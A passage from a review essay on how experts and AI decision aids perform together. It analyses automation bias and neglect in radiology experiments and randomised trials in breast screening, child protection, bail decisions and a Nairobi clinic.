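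In terms of overrides, the same condition is that the pair beats the model only if more than half of the expert's overrides are right, because each correct override adds one case to the model's 85 and each mistaken one takes one away. If she overrides ten times and is right in six, the pair gets 87 cases right. But she is right in only 12 of the 29 disagreements (41%), so she can't override whenever she disagrees. She needs some sign of when she is likely to be right, such as a blurred image or a fact about the patient that the model never received.

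In practice the same cases are often hard for both. The table below keeps their accuracies at 80% and 85% and changes only how many errors they share.

| Cases both get wrong | Disagreements | Expert right in | Share the pair must get right to beat the model | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 (independent) | 29 | 12 | More than 58.6% | 97% |
| 10 in 100 | 15 | 5 | More than 66.7% | 90% |
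| 15 in 100 | 5 | 0 | Impossible | 85% |

As shared errors increase, disagreements become rarer and the model is right in a larger proportion of them. In the last row, every override is a mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies this overlap mathematically for people who treat a recommendation as independent of what they already know. In its analysis, the amount of overlap and the model's ability determine whether combining person and model helps, harms or should be replaced by automation.

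### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, a model alone and the two together. These gave 370 comparisons. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. People with a model did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the model alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

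The results varied widely, and very little of the variation was due to chance. Much depended on whether people or the model performed better alone. When people outperformed the model, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the model outperformed people, the combination did worse than the model (g = −0.54). One team in the collection ran the same experiment on different tasks with a model that was right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model, which is less than the 73% they would have reached by always following it. If people's and the model's errors on the reviews were independent, people made the right choice in about 60% of their disagreements with the model, and would have needed 69% to match its accuracy.

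Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the model. It is also possible that people mostly keep their own answers and take the model's when they are unsure. They would then probably end up somewhat above their own unaided level, whether the model is excellent or mediocre. That result counts as complementarity for people who started above the model and as a loss for those who started far below it.

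These figures are for older systems, mostly simple classifiers, and many participants were students or paid online workers. The losses were concentrated in tasks with a fixed set of options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19), but with only 34 comparisons, the true effect could be zero.

### Radiologists who gave the model too little weight

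A meta-analysis can show that combining experts with models disappoints, but not much about how. The best source on that is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. They read chest X-rays from 324 past patients under four conditions: the image alone, the image with a model's predictions, the image with the patient's clinical history, or all three. For each possible abnormality, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The model, a 2019 academic system called CheXpert, gave a probability for each abnormality from the image alone. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers took the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

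The model matched that panel better than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the model's by 18.3%, but on average they became no more accurate and took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the model lacked. A statistical formula that combined their unaided readings with the model's predictions reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the model alone, so their readings added some useful information to the model's predictions.

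The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Advice helped when the model was confident that an abnormality was absent, or when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when the model was uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident that no abnormality was present.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the two sources:

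log(final odds) = b × log(model's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The odds are the chance that the abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The model's evidence is how many times more often such a prediction occurs when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. An ideal reasoner would give both the model's evidence (b) and her own opinion (d) a weight of 1. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, so the expert gives the model too little weight relative to her own opinion, and automation bias means b is larger than d. The best-fitting estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88.

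For example, suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality (odds of 1 to 4), and the model's prediction is eight times as common when the abnormality is present as when it is absent. If the prediction is independent of what she saw, the correct odds are 8 to 4, or a 67% chance. With the estimated weights, she would put the chance at only about 34%.

The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the model's prediction as fresh evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had read. Neglect alone can't explain why advice sometimes made them worse, because someone who gives her own information its proper weight and underreacts to advice still moves in the right direction, and the paper proves that she can only gain from it. Suppose a radiologist sees a kind of hazy patch for which the model usually gives a 60% chance of fluid, and this time it gives 30%. She has already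 taken the patch into account, so she should lower her estimate a little. But 30% may still be well above the rate of fluid among patients in general, so if she forgets that she and the model are looking at the same patch, she will raise her estimate. On average, the radiologists raised their estimates when the model's prediction was between 20% and 60%, where an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

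Only 16% of the radiologists said afterwards that they thought the software was inaccurate, and 48% improved with its advice. Experience did not reliably predict who would improve, although a 2026 analysis that Agarwal and colleagues cite found larger gains among radiologists with a realistic view of their own accuracy. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in another experiment. Its participants kept giving weight to their first assessments even though the model was often more accurate.

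### Experts who followed wrong advice

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Aviation research first described automation bias, in which people follow automated advice even when the available evidence shows it is wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where wrong advice replaces a correct judgement, from errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because no alert appeared.

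The best-known test of errors of commission is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

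In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), with and without a model's help. On some scans, the model marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The right-hand columns show how often readers rated those scans as completely clear.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms correct, right suggestion | Mammograms correct, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, no model | Brain scans rated clear, model's false alarm |
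|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but it fully protected readers only in the brain-scan study, where each percentage is based on just 30 readings. The mammogram figures also somewhat overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. They compare images shown with wrong suggestions to images shown with right ones, which presumably raised the scores in the first column.

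Errors of omission are harder to guard against because the model marks nothing for the expert to check. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without a model's prompts. On cancers that the model had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the prompts, a drop similar to that found with CAD software twenty years earlier. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the model got wrong, and ten readers is a small sample.

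This tendency may have less to do with machines than its name suggests. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Language models as advisers

In 2024, Goh and colleagues published the main trial of a language model in open-ended diagnosis. Fifty physicians worked through written cases using either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4, then a leading model. Raters scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone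 scored 92%.

Physicians might therefore have done much better by pasting each case into the model and copying its answer. The researchers suggested that some physicians wrote poor prompts and that others dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but the trial tested neither explanation. Sánchez's explanation, also untested, is that a radiologist can check a circled spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one.

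A language model's errors can mislead even trained physicians. In a later trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six cases and could choose to consult a language model. For half of them, the researchers planted clinically serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. Sánchez reports that this group reasoned less accurately than the other. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

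Wrong advice can also change how doctors manage a patient whose images they have read correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which residents (doctors in specialist training) received incorrect risk estimates with breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate, which an experiment that recorded only the category would not have detected.

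*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews two experiments outside medicine, both led by the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua. In a 2022 study, recruiters with a better model read résumés less carefully and judged them less accurately than recruiters whose model was deliberately imperfect. In a 2023 study, management consultants using a language model completed 12.2% more tasks, and worked 25.1% faster, when the work suited the model. On a task chosen to be just beyond the model's abilities, their answers were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than those of consultants without it. The consultants had no clear sign of which tasks the model could handle.

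The most informative recent experiment concerns fact-checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked lay participants to judge whether statements were true or false, with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o, a leading model when they ran the experiment in 2024. They measured how often people classified statements correctly at each probability the model gave. If the model is well calibrated, someone who simply follows it will be right 95% of the time when it puts the chance that a statement is true at either 95% or 5%. When the model was confident, people did significantly worse than they would have by following it, so they were overriding it too often.

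The fact-checkers gave the model's advice too little weight for different reasons from the radiologists. They responded about as much as they should to the model's probabilities, but were overconfident in their own information. They also put in less effort when the model was confident, as the recruiters had, although this had little effect on their accuracy. So people can give a model's advice too little weight and still work less hard because of it.

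### How neglect and automation bias can both be true

The findings conflict partly because researchers count different cases. The radiologist who should have moved from 20% to 67% moved only to 34%. If she recommends a follow-up whenever the chance is above 30%, the model's advice has changed her decision, even though she gave it far too little weight. If the patient is healthy, researchers who count only cases where the advice was wrong will conclude that the model misled her, while researchers who analyse all her cases will find automation neglect.

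Following advice that turns out to be wrong can also be reasonable. An ideal reasoner in her position would have reached 67% and recommended the same follow-up. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them some reason to trust the next one. Following a planted error shows bias in the strict sense only if the image contained enough evidence to reject it, which is probably easier to establish for a harmless blood vessel than for a borderline mammogram.

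The tasks also differed in the form of the advice. Dratsch's system gave a finished answer on the same scale the radiologists used, so accepting it took no further work. CheXpert gave probabilities, which each radiologist had to combine with their own view. Finished answers may well lead to more automation bias, and probabilities to more neglect, but no experiment described here compares the two directly. In both imaging studies, inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow wrong advice. Neglect seems more likely when an expert has already reached a firm view, as some physicians may have done in the GPT-4 trial.

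In their chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order in which radiologists read cases with and without the model affected diagnostic quality, although there is a similar reason to expect that it would. Someone who sees the advice first may search the image for support for it, and someone who has already made a judgement has an opinion to defend. The result suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The experiment used three designs. In one, radiologists saw each patient only once, under a randomly assigned condition. In another, they saw each patient four times, at least two weeks apart, in varying order. In the third, they read 50 patients without the model and then again with it.

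### Explanations, first impressions and separate caseloads

Developers often respond to these problems by having the model explain itself, for instance with a heatmap of the parts of an image that influenced its prediction. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, neither explanations nor displays of the model's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and models performed together. A pilot study in mammography, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, tested explanations and attempts to influence radiologists' attitudes to AI beforehand. The radiologists often looked at the heatmap, sometimes before the suggestion itself, but their errors did not differ significantly between the groups. They diagnosed correctly 78% of the time after a correct suggestion and incorrectly 72% of the time after an incorrect one. Greengrass points out that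 many explanations are separate outputs that may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so the clinician has to check the explanation as well.

Explanations may work better when people can find out whether the model was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, the human and model together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When participants had both, the pair tended to do better (g = 0.30), although this rests on 24 comparisons and the true figure could be zero. None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed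 in other ways. Many experts are closer to the participants without feedback. A radiologist, for example, may have to wait two years to learn that she missed a cancer.

Experts can be asked to commit to a judgement before they see the advice, an approach that resembles D'Orsi's rule for reading mammograms. The third design in the chest X-ray experiment came close to testing this. Its 35 radiologists had recorded an opinion on every patient before seeing the model's predictions, and they still underweighted the predictions and ignored the overlap. The procedure leaves a useful record of the unaided opinion, but it doesn't teach experts how far to move from that opinion.

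A third approach is to divide the cases between the model and the expert instead of combining their judgements. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how radiologists used the model's advice, it would be best to leave most cases either to the model alone or to a radiologist without the model. Rajpurkar, who co-wrote that paper, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for separate roles in radiology. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) outlines their proposals, which include letting a model clear normal scans and pass the abnormal ones to a radiologist. They have not yet tested these arrangements in clinics. Only three experiments in the meta-analysis divided a task into parts for the person and parts for the model, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could easily have been due to chance.

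The fact-checking experiment did test a division of cases. In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used the results of a first round to predict how five arrangements would perform, then ran all five. They planned the second round for 2,000 participants, each judging eight statements under each arrangement. The best arrangement used the model's answer when its confidence was high and gave the other statements to people, along with the model's probability. Hiding the probability from those people made no detectable difference, so nearly all the gain came from dividing the cases. When people decided every case, showing them the probability was clearly better than showing nothing, and a three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact number. All five results were within 1.6 percentage points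 of the predictions.

Dividing cases relies on the model being right when it is confident, and on people accepting that no human will look at some cases. It may also become less useful as models improve. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best arrangement would still send a substantial number of statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. They calculated this from the earlier participants' behaviour, not from a new experiment.

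### What the laboratory leaves out

Berger and colleagues report that a typical experiment in the meta-analysis lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. A radiologist who uses the same product for a year has far more opportunity to learn where it fails, and also to stop checking it. In three of the experiments, the team could follow participants from case to case, and found that participants moved towards a better model over time only when they had informative signals to learn from.

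Experimenters also include far more diseased patients and model errors than a clinic would see, because otherwise they would need thousands of cases to observe a few mistakes. In Dratsch's test set, 30% of suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced readers scored 79.7% when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, which averages out to about 62%. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and the readers behaved in the same way, the average would be 77%. But they might not, since people who rarely see a model make a mistake have less reason to stay alert. In MASAI, a large randomised trial in Swedish breast screening, radiologists found more cancers with a model's support, even though readers in the laboratory were easily misled.

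*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that a high proportion of cancers in a reading list may unconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold for recall, changing how she judges every image. This also matters when a model removes the easy normal scans from her list. Cancers then make up a larger share of what remains, and her accuracy on an ordinary list may no longer be a good guide to her accuracy on the scans she now reads.

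Participants might be careless because no patient depends on their answers. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. They also found that participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients. Neither check reproduces the fear of a lawsuit, which could push a doctor to follow the model or to order more tests regardless of its prediction.

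Participants also work alone, whereas a hospital radiologist can ask a colleague or phone the doctor who ordered the scan. Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so the second could catch an error that the model led the first to make. But if both see the model's marks, they are more likely to make the same mistakes, which makes the second reading a weaker check.

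## Randomised trials in working services

In a randomised trial in a working service, researchers let chance decide which patients, families or defendants the staff handle in a new way, and compare what later happens to them with what happens to the rest. The staff have their usual workload, disease is as rare as it normally is, and wrong decisions harm people. Such a trial can test, for example, the effect of replacing the second radiologist with screening software. A laboratory experiment can't test this properly, because cancers that the remaining radiologist missed might take two years to appear.

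A randomised trial in a working service tests a model together with the way people use it, including who looks at each case, what they know when they look, and what the organisation does with the time saved. The same model could do well when used one way and badly when used another, so a good trial result doesn't show that the software will work as well in a hospital that uses it differently.

### One radiologist or two

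The largest trial so far is MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national breast-screening programme to one of two arrangements. In the standard arrangement, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). In this arrangement, the radiologists also used the software to help them detect cancer (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

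The rule accounts for nearly all of the reduction in work. If a tenth of women score 10, then out of every 100 women, 90 need one reading and 10 need two. That makes 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%, and the trial measured 44%.

Sánchez gives the main results:

| | With the software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
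| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers missed by screening that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's final round. They are the best available check on what a screening programme misses.

The increase in cancers found is unlikely to be due to chance (ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). The reduction in interval cancers is much less certain. About 82 women had them in the group screened with the software, compared with 93 in the other group, and the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore did not establish that the software cuts interval cancers by 12%, as AusDoc's headline said. The researchers did show what they had set out to show, that the new arrangement was not appreciably worse on this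 measure, which is impressive given that it involved 44% less reading.

The figures also raise a question about overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have troubled the woman. The new arrangement found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Some might have become dangerous by then, and others might never have. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the software group, it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Fenton raised much the same doubt about the early growths that radiologists found with CAD.

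Encouragingly, fewer of the interval cancers in the software group were invasive (75, against 89) or had reached a larger size or later stage (38, against 48). Later screening rounds should also help, because if the software found real threats earlier, that group should have fewer cancers left to find next time. But Sánchez points out that none of MASAI's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Nor did they measure how well the radiologists could read without the software after months of using it.

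The trial also can't separate the effects of the different parts of the arrangement. The radiologists had scores and marks on the images, and in the highest-scoring group they had a list with far more cancers than usual. The trial had no third group in which, for instance, two radiologists read everything with the software's marks. A hospital that copied only the rule about second readings would be using an arrangement that MASAI did not test.

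### A score that social workers consulted but did not follow

American child-protection agencies receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year and can't visit every family. In one large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to review new reports, and they send an investigator in about 30% of cases. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested what happened when these teams could consult a risk score.

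The score ran from 1 to 20 and ranked children by the chance that the agency would place them in foster care within two years. It came from a regression model fitted to about 500,000 earlier reports. The model used the family's past records, nearly all of which the workers could look up themselves. It did not use the new allegation, which somebody read aloud at the meeting before the team looked at the score.

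Grimon and Mills randomised households, and a family kept its assignment if it was reported again. If they had randomised each report separately, many families with repeated reports would have ended up in both groups. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. For control families, the screen showed no score and the team worked as usual.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the agency's decisions affect much less than they affect its own files. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions with an injury, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. This difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). All six were less common among these children,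 but none of the differences was significant by itself. Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance, but not the way of combining them. A simpler count of the relevant visits gives a weaker result (13% fewer, p = 0.10). A benefit seems more likely than not, but the evidence is weaker than the 21% figure suggests.

The workers recorded the score in their notes for at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available. However, they did not investigate high-scoring children any more often than the control teams did. The total number of investigations hardly changed, but the workers chose different families to investigate. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group. The children whom the teams decided not to investigate also seemed to come to less harm afterwards, although that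 difference was only marginally significant.

There are good reasons not to follow such a score. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already been through an investigation in the previous year, and another visit might have added little. The score predicts how likely a child is to end up in foster care, but the team has to decide where a visit would help. The same difference between risk and the effect of treatment caused the problem in the radiotherapy example. State law also requires an investigation of some allegations, whatever the family's record.

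Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising a long and disorganised history, which left the team more time to consider what was new. When the score was available, the notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time. The benefit was also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted more than 15 minutes. But no group in the trial saw a meaningless number, so any score on the screen might have reminded the team to think about the family's history.

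An agency that judged this tool by how often its workers agreed with it might well have scrapped it. Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the score, this rule did not do detectably better than workers who had access to the score, and it would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. In the trial, teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other children with similar scores. This gap largely disappeared among teams that had the score, but only 170 of the children were Black, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

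*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which randomised access to a score across 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Staff decisions moved towards the score. More of the children at the highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while little changed for the others, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Later reports are a weaker measure than hospital admissions, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the reported family. The extra placements could also make the score self-fulfilling if it predicts foster care, as Colorado's does.

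### A points score in a bail court

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first court appearance can require cash bail or release the defendant on a signature alone. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment in which the judge received a risk score only in randomly chosen cases.

The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, is much simpler than the models in the other trials. It assigns points for the defendant's age and a few facts about past charges and convictions, and the points can be added up by hand. According to Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*, researchers developed it from past cases and left out race and gender. The points give a rating from one to six for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A fixed formula then turns these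 into a recommendation for a signature or cash bail.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the experiment. The researchers knew the recommendation in every case, including those where the judge did not see it:

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature | 54.1% | 57.3% |
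| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Cash bail recommended, signature given | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Signature recommended, cash bail given | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Adding the first two rows gives agreement of 69.9% without the score and 75.5% with it, so the judge moved towards the recommendations. Cash bail was about equally common in both groups (25.2% and 25.6%), so the score mostly changed who had to pay rather than how many people did.

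To find out whether these were better choices, Ben-Michael and colleagues used randomisation to get round the problem of selective labels. Suppose there are 100 defendants in each group. Some unknown number of them would stay out of trouble if released on a signature, and because the groups are random, that number should be about the same in both. If the judge releases 60 of the defendants who would stay out of trouble without the score and 62 with it, the score has prevented two unnecessary demands for bail, whatever the unknown number is. The method gives the difference in the number of mistakes between the groups, but not the total in either.

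Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between decisions made with and without the score, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Following the score alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's. It recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, and many of those defendants would have behaved well if released on a signature bond.

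These are interim data, which the paper uses to illustrate its method, not to report the experiment's final result. They also come from a single judge, as Grimon and Mills point out, and another judge might use the score better or ignore it. Still, they are consistent with Dyevre's (2026) research review in *Man and Machine*, which concludes that risk scores in criminal courts have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

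The score's simplicity limits what we can conclude about learned systems. A judge can probably take in a defendant's age and record about as quickly as the score, so the score had little to add. A model that found patterns in hundreds of variables might give the judge new information. But simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because the Colorado model was also a fairly plain regression on records the workers could already see. Perhaps a summary was more useful there because the records were longer and the team had only minutes to read them.

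### A language-model safety check in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi. It first added reminders based on decision trees to its electronic records, but these could not cover the variety of patients its clinicians see. Its later system, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI language model to check the clinician's notes at several points during a visit. The screen shows green if the check finds no problem and yellow for a moderate concern. If it shows red, the clinician has to look at the warning before continuing.

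*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

This is a much better result than physicians achieved in the GPT-4 trial with written cases. One likely reason is that those physicians had to decide what to ask, whereas AI Consult checked every visit automatically and usually didn't interrupt. Penda had tried an earlier language-model assistant and concluded that the tool had to intervene at important decisions without giving clinicians too many alerts. Penda also worked closely with clinicians to get them to use AI Consult, and another clinic that installed the same software without this effort might benefit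 much less.

The physicians who rated the errors were independent, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in a good result, so the trial should be replicated independently. The physicians judged the care from the notes, and AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some apparent errors may have disappeared because clinicians recorded examinations they would have done anyway. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so to show an effect on health, a trial would need to include a great many patients or measure a rarer and more serious outcome, such as hospital admission.

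### Better judgements or better use of attention

A service can improve because its staff judge each case better, or because they spend their time on the cases that need it. Other hospitals can copy the second kind of improvement more easily, because adopting a rule about who reads which scans is easier than changing how people think.

In MASAI, the rule about second readings explains the saving in work but can hardly explain the extra cancers found. No woman in the software group had more readings than she would have had under the standard arrangement, and most had fewer. Radiologists must have found most of the extra cancers because they judged the scans differently, influenced by the marks, the scores or the knowledge that a case was high-risk. Part of the difference may be that they were more willing to call women back. In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists recalled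 2.2% with the software and 2.0% without it.

Colonoscopy is a simpler case because the software does not change how work is allocated. It marks possible growths on the live video while the doctor examines the bowel. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Here the benefit comes from seeing more in each patient, although most of the extra adenomas were small and the trial did not measure whether anyone avoided cancer.

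The Colorado teams investigated about as many families as before but chose different ones. They made those choices themselves, and the choices did not match the ranking by score. If Grimon and Mills's explanation is right, the teams allocated investigations better because they understood the individual cases better. The judge in Dane County also changed who got which decision, but with no detectable benefit. So shifting attention can save work by itself, as it did in Sweden, but it helps the people concerned only if the new choices are made for better reasons.

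Penda's result looks most like an improvement in individual judgement, because each warning concerned a specific decision about one patient. But the red and yellow signals also showed busy clinicians which visits deserved a second look. The study did not test the signals without the explanations, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### After the trial

A trial tests one version of an arrangement over a limited period. MASAI enrolled women between April 2021 and December 2022 and published its final results in January 2026. It used version 1.7.0 of a product called Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). A hospital that buys the product because of the trial may well receive a later version. That version might distribute its scores differently, even if it is more accurate. If it gave a score of 10 to 5% of women instead of 10%, half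 as many women would have their mammograms read by two radiologists under the trial's rule. New scanners or a change in the women who attend could have a similar effect without any software update.

Staff may also change how they use a model over the years, and the Colorado trial offers a little evidence on this. The benefit was about the same for children who entered in each of the first three quarters of the trial, but there was no sign of a benefit for those who entered in the last quarter. This is most likely because the last group had very little time in which to be admitted to hospital, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real decline.

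Services also tend to stop randomising when the trial ends, and sometimes before anyone knows the result. In Colorado the score became available for every family. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that Dane County would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The experiment's final report, summarised in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), came out four years later. Once the score is available in every case, a service can use only its own records to detect a gradual decline or a sudden fault, such as the one that gave child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, some wrong scores.

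## Records of systems in daily use: agreement, override and workload

A hospital's files show what the software predicted, what the radiologist reported and how many scans she read that month, but seldom whether she was right.

### An orange alert for blood clots

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines an American hospital system that introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. Eight sites started using it between August 2019 and July 2022. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, and begin several years before the software arrived. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious image. Other scans keep their place and get a grey marker.

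On average, radiologists reported a clot in 84% of the scans the model flagged, and no clot in 97% of those it didn't flag. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the model's negative results more readily than its positive ones. The raw counts suggest a duller explanation. The researchers had the model's predictions for 53,880 scans, and out of every 10,000 of these:

| | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported no clot |
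|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the scan | 892 | 174 |
| Model did not flag it | 157 | 8,777 |

Radiologists disagreed with the model on 174 of the 1,066 scans it flagged (16%) and 157 of the 8,934 it did not flag (2%). The counts are similar, but the rates are far apart. Two radiologists who never saw each other's reports would show a similar gap in rates, because most patients have no clot.

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the model's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They disagreed with the model on 2% to 3% of unflagged scans throughout.

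Radiologists may have learned from their patients' later progress that the model was usually right, or they may have stopped checking its output, which would be automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because their main record of the diagnosis is the radiologist's own report, written after the model produced its output.

Suppose a system flags possible clots, and 85 of every 100 flags are correct. In the first year, radiologists reject 30 of every 100 flags, including all 15 wrong ones, so they make 15 mistakes by rejecting correct flags. In the second year, they reject only 12. If all 12 are wrong, the radiologists make three mistakes, by accepting the remaining wrong flags. If only two of the 12 are wrong, they make 23 mistakes, by rejecting ten correct flags and accepting 13 wrong ones. The rejection rate falls from 30% to 12% in both cases, so the rate alone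 does not show whether radiologists made fewer mistakes.

Specialists who don't know the model's output could find out which happened by re-reading a random sample of flagged scans from each year. The sample would have to include flags that the radiologists accepted, because automation bias would show up as a growing share of false flags among those. Withholding the model's output for a random set of scans would also show whether the model changes diagnoses at all. The share of scans on which radiologists reported a clot hardly changed after the software was introduced (10.1% before, 10.3% after).

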